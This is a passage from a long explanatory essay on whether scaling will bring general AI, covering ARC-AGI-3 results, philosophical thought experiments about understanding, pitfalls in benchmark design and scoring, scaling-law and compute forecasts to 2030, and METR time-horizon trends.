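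Chollet's side still has two replies. The first is that the count of actions begins when the game does, so it excludes everything the model learned beforehand. That is vastly more than any player has read and may include many similar games, though the human players had presumably seen a video game before too. The second is that the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not call it AGI, and it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the test, makes the same point in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, and adds that an unsolved ARC-AGI-3 would show that AGI had not arrived.

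That position is consistent, but if failing a test is strong evidence that something is missing, passing it must be at least some evidence that nothing is. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. It will test what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Models may well do badly on it at first, as they did on each earlier version, so a low opening score will be weak evidence of what scaling cannot do.

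The games are also a better test of Marcus's recipe than proofs are, because the rules are new and nobody supplies a checker. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 percent to 95 percent with no change to its weights. It apparently needed an explicit, symbolic world model, as Marcus would have predicted, but the language model wrote the program itself. Astra went further and, without access to code, invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a plan for moving two coloured parts. Marcus can fairly credit the symbols for the success. But if networks produce symbols when they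 need them, nobody has to build them in, and this part of his disagreement with believers in scaling becomes quite small.

### Learning on the job

A new employee who is of little use in the first week may be indispensable after a year, whereas a language model's weights stay the same however long it works for someone. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 states that the model "does not learn from experience". Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that building a system that takes in a stream of input and keeps updating its understanding is "a big open problem", and that AGI is impossible without solving it. Sutton's criticism of language models is similar. But Kanazawa thinks language models already have "a very good world model" that people don't understand, so one can make this objection without accepting LeCun's.

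The usual reply is that models learn without changing their weights, by keeping what they find out in the context window and in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about a game's rules, then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. These remain available when the context window fills up. The agent scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card and an open model not trained on the test games.

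So a system with fixed weights can learn something new. But the rules of a small game fit on a page, unlike much of what people learn at work. An editor who has handled a thousand manuscripts could not write a page of notes that would make a beginner equally good. Developers can change a model's weights by retraining it on records of its work, but networks tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones. A fair test would give a system and a newly hired person the same unfamiliar job for six months and compare how much each improves. If the system levels off after a few weeks while the person keeps improving, the objection stands, however good the system was on the first day.

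### Competence in patches

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is among those who take a middle view. They hold that the models have real but uneven competence, and that nobody can predict very well where it will fail. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" and then repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse.

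GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of patchy competence. It proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, and scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In the same month, it scored only 7.8 percent on games that ordinary people can finish. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviewed 160 replays of two slightly older models, found that they often understood what a particular action did but had a false picture of the game as a whole, as we would expect if their competence is patchy too.

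Four months after that analysis, Astra had nearly solved the test. So the patches exist, but a gap in one model is weak evidence that the next will have it. The middle view is worth arguing over only if it includes a claim about how the gaps close. One version is that developers fill each gap after someone points it out, and people keep finding new ones just as easily. A believer in scaling expects new gaps to become increasingly hard to find.

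### What each side should expect

The table lists the sceptics' predictions and, briefly, what believers in scaling expect. Most of the conditions that would refute a prediction are inferred from the sceptics' arguments, because sceptics more often describe what models lack than what would change their minds. "Changed" marks a prediction that a sceptic has given up.

| Crux | Believers expect | Sceptics predict | Would refute the sceptics |
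|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Steady gains | Gains level off wherever a computer can't check the answer | Today's designs, made larger, keep improving at work that only people can judge |
| World models | They form by themselves | LeCun: they won't form from text. Marcus: reliable ones need symbolic parts. Changed: ARC Prize no longer expects models to need more trial and error than people in new games | For LeCun, a household robot that runs on today's kind of network and copes in strange homes. For Marcus, a bare model that stays reliable on questions chosen in advance as far from its training data |
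| Self-representation | Real self-knowledge | Models mostly imitate how people talk about themselves, and don't update from their own experience | Self-reports follow changes that researchers make inside the network |
| Absurd premises | Reliable rejection | Developers fix the published examples and new ones still work | Several generations in a row reject fresh examples and still answer odd but sensible questions |
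| Original proofs | New ideas, little steering | LeCun: success is no surprise. Marcus: it depends on symbolic tools | For Marcus, long and correct new proofs from a bare model. LeCun's argument survives either way |
| New hypotheses | Real discoveries | Models apply known ideas but rarely invent one; Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks they lack the creative leap | Experiments repeatedly confirm explanations that a model proposed without a person's hint |

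## How to judge a test of understanding or ability

Some philosophers and linguists think that nothing a language model writes could show that it understands language. If they are right, everything that believers in scaling predict could come true without settling whether the models understand anything. The best-known arguments for this view are three thought experiments, which rule out different kinds of evidence.

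### The octopus, the locked room and the tape

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and write to each other through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, O can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

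O handles small talk well, since its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller predict that O's reply will now reveal the deception to A, if A survives.

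The argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. A text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns from text alone has no access to what the speakers intended. Bender and Koller compare it to a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub but never shown what any of them does with an input, and nobody would expect that model to be able to run a program.

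Bender and Koller make a claim about meaning, and they also predict that any system that has learned only from text will fail a sensitive enough test. That prediction can be checked, but their question about the bear and the sticks turned out to be a poor test. In 2019, GPT-2 answered it with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but they have read survival manuals, whereas the octopus O had read only two people's messages.

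Bender and Koller also exempt systems that learn from more than text, for instance from pictures. They accept that even code might be enough if it includes unit tests, which pair an input with the correct output, and if the learner can recognise them as such. Developers now train the leading models on images and on the results of running code, so the argument, read strictly, no longer covers them. Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a text paired with its translation. They write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. No test could refute the argument if its defenders always concluded that the task a model had passed doesn't require understanding.

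*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that a machine could pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first by their shapes, then a third with rules for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

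The usual objection is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised program forms a second system inside Searle, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle answers that the only reason to believe in this second system is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. That is fair, but Searle also assumes that nothing inside him can understand Chinese unless he does, which his opponents reject. No observation would help either side. Even a detailed world model found inside a network wouldn't help, since Searle would regard it as more manipulation of symbols.

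In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A team of programmers picks out every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
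3. They record all these conversations on tape.
4. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
5. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the grandmasters deserve the credit for the brilliant chess. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Unlike Searle, he allows that a different program, with its own ways of learning and solving problems, could be intelligent.

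### Why size and inspection matter

Block estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, the tape would have to hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is enough for his purpose, but an argument against language models needs a machine that could exist. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it cannot be looking up whole conversations.

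In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how critics have used this point against Searle. They argue that we could explain how a compact, efficient program holds a good conversation only by supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to conclude that such a program would be conscious. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) goes further, calling the Chinese room impossible because Searle's lookup table would grow exponentially with the length of the questions and he could never answer in time. This objection works against a lookup table, but Searle allows the rules to be any program, including a compact one.

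A network might also fall between Block's tape and real reasoning. Block suggests a smaller store of conversations plus a bag of tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program. ELIZA could answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Such a mixture is close to the "bags of heuristics" that some sceptics see in language models, and no calculation of size rules it out.

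Researchers can test whether a system has only memorised answers by giving it new inputs. As Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, while a system with a method for multiplying can work it out. Some sceptics reply that models do approximate retrieval, which means finding stored items similar to the input. For example, a translation program that files words by their pairs of letters could translate "kitty" into French correctly without having seen the word, because it resembles "kitten". Yetman answers that this program is already comparing the input with learned representations. That's true, but it is a weak standard, because a program can represent letter pairs without representing cats.

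Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. According to Yetman, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state is among the causes of that behaviour. Probes and interventions can help check these conditions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein compare such experiments with the main philosophical theories of representation. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have beliefs and desires.

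Tests can settle disputes about ability, meaning whether a system can do something. Together with inspection of the system, they can also settle disputes about mechanism, meaning whether it uses lookup, rules of thumb or a representation of the situation. They cannot settle whether a system grasps meaning in Searle's sense, because Searle and his opponents expect to observe the same things. All six cruxes can be stated as questions about ability or mechanism.

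### How far a result should move someone

A result supports one view over another to the extent that it was likelier if that view is true. In symbols,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if the model has the ability) / P(result if it lacks it)

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a certain kind of reasoning. The model then passes a test whose questions had leaked into its training data. A model with the ability would pass with probability 0.9, but a model without it might pass with probability 0.6 by using memorized answers. A pass is 1.5 times as likely for a model with the ability, so the odds that this model has it should rise from even to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. If the questions were new and had no shortcuts, a model without the ability might pass with probability only 0.1. A pass would then be 9 times as likely for a model with the ability, and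 the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

Now suppose the model fails, but the testers used a confusing format and gave it no room to write out its steps. A model with the ability would fail such a test with probability 0.4, and a model without it would fail with probability 0.9. Confidence that the model has the ability should fall to about 31 percent, whereas a failure on a well-run test would lower it to 10 percent.

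| Result | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, leaked questions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Pass, clean test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Failure, poor elicitation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Failure, clean test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Failure, leaked questions | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The last row shows that a bad test can be informative in only one direction. If the answers were in a model's training data, passing means little, but a model that still fails probably lacks the ability.

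Weak results add up only if they are independent. Six independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would outweigh one clean pass, but six passes on tests that leaked from the same website are worth little more than one. People who start with different beliefs can reasonably still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A clean pass should move someone who started at 10 percent to 50 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent to 90 percent.

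These probabilities are invented, and in real cases people will argue about them. They should do so before the test, because afterwards they will be tempted to decide that their own view predicted the result.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what a system is capable of) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away successes.

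A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. It may receive the word "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". If it then miscounts the letters, its problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning, according to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). A base model may be unable to answer the question about Maxi's chocolate in the required format but still give the correct cupboard a higher probability than the wrong one. Van Duijn and colleagues credit this point to a 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating such probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

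The shuffled-alphabet puzzles of Lewis and Mitchell show how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks the ability being tested or some other skill the test requires. Lewis and Mitchell took the models' poor scores as evidence that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, whose earlier study had found that models were good at such puzzles, replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet. Models of that time couldn't count reliably without running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

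A believer in scaling could explain away any failure like this, so the explanation has to be testable. Testers should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the score rises. If it doesn't, they should count the failure against the model. They also need a standard for success. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. The method need not be human, so a network is competent at addition if its method works on new numbers, even if no person would add that way.

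### What goes wrong with tests

Contamination makes a model without the ability more likely to pass. For example, models tested on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives contamination as the likely reason.

A model can also learn to pass a particular test without having seen its questions. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments after training on practice questions of the same kind. Niven and Kao, whose 2019 study Bender and Koller describe, added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer. BERT's score then fell to chance. A field can do something similar by keeping whichever methods raise the score on a popular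 benchmark. Bean and colleagues regard this as contamination in effect, even if no answers leak.

Unreported repeated attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in twenty tries, and a reader who sees only the success will badly overrate it. Phuong and colleagues, whom Bean and colleagues cite as a good example, ran repeated trials and reported the results. Their highest scores came from outputs that the models seldom produced, so the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to. For the same reason, the number of problems attempted matters when a company announces new proofs.

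A judge may also pass bad answers or reject good ones, and the judge is increasingly another language model. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check whether 2,189 articles met three criteria for their review, and compared its decisions with people's on a sample of 50. The model scored 84 percent on a measure that counts both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions. People then checked the 522 articles it had accepted, but not all the ones it had rejected. This was reasonable for sorting articles, and they reported the error rate. But when a test compares two models, a judge with a similar error rate could easily account for a gap of a few points between their scores.

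GSM8K also shows how people can mistake a system's score for that of the model alone. Its creators gave their model a calculator because they wanted to measure reasoning, not arithmetic. If other testers leave the calculator out, the two scores measure different things. Bean and colleagues would avoid this by having the model give an expression for the scoring program to calculate. For agents, *When Agents Fail* (2026) recommends crossed comparisons, in which testers run several models in the same harness and the same model in several harnesses, with the same tasks, tools and limits. It also separates whether the agent solved the task from whether the run ended normally in a state the tester could score, so that a crash in the harness isn't mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

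Poor elicitation can make a capable model fail. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. The test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", though its weights had not changed. A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have recorded a failure of common sense. Elicitation was also at issue when people asked GPT-3 nonsense questions.

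Comparisons between models and people are misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

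People sometimes do better than models in a matched comparison. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three leading models of that year by having them control a figure in a simulated arena, where they had to get round obstacles, keep track of hidden objects and use tools. In an earlier study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 had done the same 40 tasks, and they did better than the models. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison is more informative than one between a model's score and a guess about what any child could do.

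### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A test can avoid all these faults and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or personality, its construct validity. AIME, an American mathematics exam, uses numbers that people can handle without a calculator, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but its creators also presented it as a test of reasoning, and it is less clear how scores on it relate to logical reasoning in general.

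Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to see how common such problems are. The reviewers found at least one weakness in almost every paper. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, 32 percent compared models with people, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

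The review shows that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. But the review required judgment, and when two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, and everything since 2024, including ARC-AGI-3.

### Seven questions to ask about a result

1. What does the result supposedly show, and about what: a bare model, a system with tools, or a system with people guiding it?
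2. Before the test, how likely would each side have thought this result? If they would have given about the same answer, it shouldn't change anyone's mind.
3. Could the model have seen the questions, or could its developers have trained it for this kind of test? Does the score hold up on new versions?
4. Did the testers give the model a suitable format, enough time and the tools that the claim allows? If it failed, did removing a likely obstacle help?
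5. How did people do on the same tasks, with the same instructions, practice and aids?
6. How many attempts were there, including the ones that failed?
7. Who or what judged the answers, and how often does that judge make mistakes?

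## Whether scaling will continue to 2030 and what it buys

Someone who asks whether scaling will continue may be asking whether developers will keep using more computation, whether doing so will keep improving the models, or whether the models will improve at everything and not just at tasks a computer can check. The answers can differ, because a company could train a model with a thousand times more computation than today's models use and gain very little, or gain a lot in programming and hardly anything in judgment.

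### What a scaling law predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss is the average penalty per token for imperfect prediction, as in the detective example but with natural logarithms. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because even a perfect reader can't always tell which word comes next. A/N^a is the loss from too small a network, and B/D^b is the loss from too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

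Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more weights and more text. With the best split, the reducible loss (everything except E) falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is the training compute. Here ab/(a+b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. If C grows a thousandfold, the reducible loss falls to 1,000^(−0.154), or about 35 percent, of its earlier value. That would take about 23 times as many weights and 44 times as much text.

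Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of Hoffmann's charts and found that the published constants fit it badly. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these constants, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to about 29 percent of its original value. The published constants give a fairly similar result here, but the two sets of predictions differ much more when text runs short.

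### Why lower loss doesn't tell you which abilities appear

The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. For a run of that size, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.80, of which 0.11 is reducible. For 10²⁹ FLOP, it gives 1.73. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens would rise from 16.5 to 17.8 percent. That improvement could come merely from better guesses at details such as surnames, so we can't infer from it whether the larger model can do original science.

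The loss is an average over all tokens, while success at a task may depend on a few of them. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in 0.6 percent of attempts. The success rate rises to 37 percent if the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and to 90 percent at 99.9 percent accuracy per step. So an ability can seem to appear suddenly while the loss declines smoothly.

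Forecasters therefore extrapolate test scores as well. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, does this but warns that the method works only for tasks on which models already show some progress. Its example of a task without such progress was to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem". Ten months later, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Epoch AI had rightly described its forecasts as a minimum, but its method did not predict one of the most important new abilities of 2026.

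### What a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the study estimated how far this growth could continue under each of four limits.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
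| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays | Set by the speed of chips and connections | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with about 10,000 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and that power would run short first, then chips. It estimated the power needed from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 chips and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer training by a factor of 3. That leaves about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres used an average of about 20 gigawatts at the time.

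Delays matter because a network has to process one batch of text and adjust its weights before it starts on the next. Developers can put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size this helps less and less. Adding more chips then does little to speed up training, though this limit is far higher than the others.

The data limit is more serious than the table suggests. With the re-estimated constants, the best use of 10²⁹ FLOP takes almost 500 trillion tokens, about twenty times what a large model trains on now. If D stops growing, the term B/D^b stops shrinking, however large the network is. With 30 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network would do no better than a well-balanced run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP according to Hoffmann's constants, or 2 × 10²⁸ according to Epoch AI's. A developer who used 10²⁹ FLOP on today's supply of text would therefore waste most of the compute.

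Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the 2025 study, estimates that public human text will last until at least 2027, and expects developers to make up the shortfall with synthetic data, which models generate. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the results. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem a thousand times and train on the solutions that run correctly, but can't filter a thousand essays on the causes of a war this way. So even if synthetic data makes up the shortfall, it may do so mainly for checkable tasks.

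### Whether anyone will pay for it

The 2025 study, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The computers for it would cost around $200 billion, but developing any one model would cost only billions because the developer would reuse the computers for other models. Epoch AI thought investors would pay if AI companies' revenues kept tripling every year.

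The study expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. If the largest training run grows a thousandfold in that time, its share of those chips has to rise about 15-fold, from 2.5 percent to almost 40 percent. If runs also keep getting 20 percent longer each year, as they have since 2010, a share of about 16 percent is enough. That's possible, but the trend can't continue for many years after 2030 unless chip production grows faster.

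The inputs to scaling are still growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of current estimates, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach about 10 trillion dollars a year by late 2030, more than anyone will pay, so this growth has to slow sharply. But much of the money goes on serving customers, so training could keep growing for a while after total spending slows.

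Power looks adequate worldwide but scarce where developers want it. According to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), the International Energy Agency projected in November that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. AI's share would add roughly 43 gigawatts of average demand, enough for one or two 6-gigawatt runs at a time alongside everything else. But the agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting growth, and that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeded what the grids there could support.

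The most prominent recent doubts come from AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but found it was running into limits on data and computation. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over from scaling. The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin notes that American voters had just rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

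Epoch AI and the panel agree that human text is getting scarce and that reasoning matters more. They disagree partly about what "scaling" means, because Epoch AI includes training on a model's own reasoning and the panel treats the turn to reasoning as a departure from scaling. Their substantive disagreement is about money. Epoch AI expects revenues to justify the investment, while the panel doesn't see the returns yet. The panel is modest about its own foresight, and Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announces a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, asks why insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

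If the largest training run grows fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it should reach about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028. A run of that size would show that the inputs were on course for 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. If the largest run were still below 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2028, developers would need more than a hundredfold increase in two years to reach 10²⁹, and it would be fair to say they had missed that target.

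### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Hoffmann's formula covers only pretraining, but developers now put much of their extra computation into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), argued that reinforcement learning is a less efficient use of computation than pretraining. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

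One bit of information about whether a proof works may be more useful than thousands of bits about word choice, so counting bits exaggerates the problem. Epoch AI also pointed out in its 2025 study that reasoning models keep improving with more reinforcement learning. But a second reason to expect a slowdown is that scaling up reinforcement learning gets more expensive as its share of training compute grows. When it takes up 1 percent, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore have come from a cheap increase that developers can't repeat.

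Longer reasoning adds to the expense of every answer because it uses more chip time. A model that reasons ten times longer takes up chip time that could otherwise serve about ten users. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the computing power of the chips, but that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

### How METR measures progress

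If these costs were already slowing progress, METR's time horizons should show it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as

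P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert takes, h is the horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, though it may finish them much sooner than a person would. If k were 1, it would be 90 percent reliable only on tasks of three hours or less, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours.

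The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks, gives the same model about 38 hours and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months.

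Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this much too conservative. In November the longest horizon was 27 hours. This shows that a single new measurement should change anyone's view only a little, though it doesn't vindicate the January forecast, because the tasks had changed in between.

### Extending the curve to 2030

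The period from November 20, 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 49 months. The table starts from 27 hours and applies three doubling times: METR's latest, the one from WeirdML, and the 196 days that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2030 | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 13.7 | 360,000 hours, or 180 working years |
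| 4.8 months | 10.3 | 34,000 hours, or 17 working years |
| 196 days | 7.7 | 5,500 hours, or 2.7 working years |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. The answers differ by a factor of more than sixty. The fastest doubling time leads to tasks that no person has ever completed, so testers couldn't measure how long a person would take. Teams take on projects of that size, and the hard part is often deciding what to do and coordinating the work, which short tasks hardly test.

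Equal multiples of human time aren't equal increases in difficulty for a model either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how human time relates to difficulty for AI on tasks that take a year.

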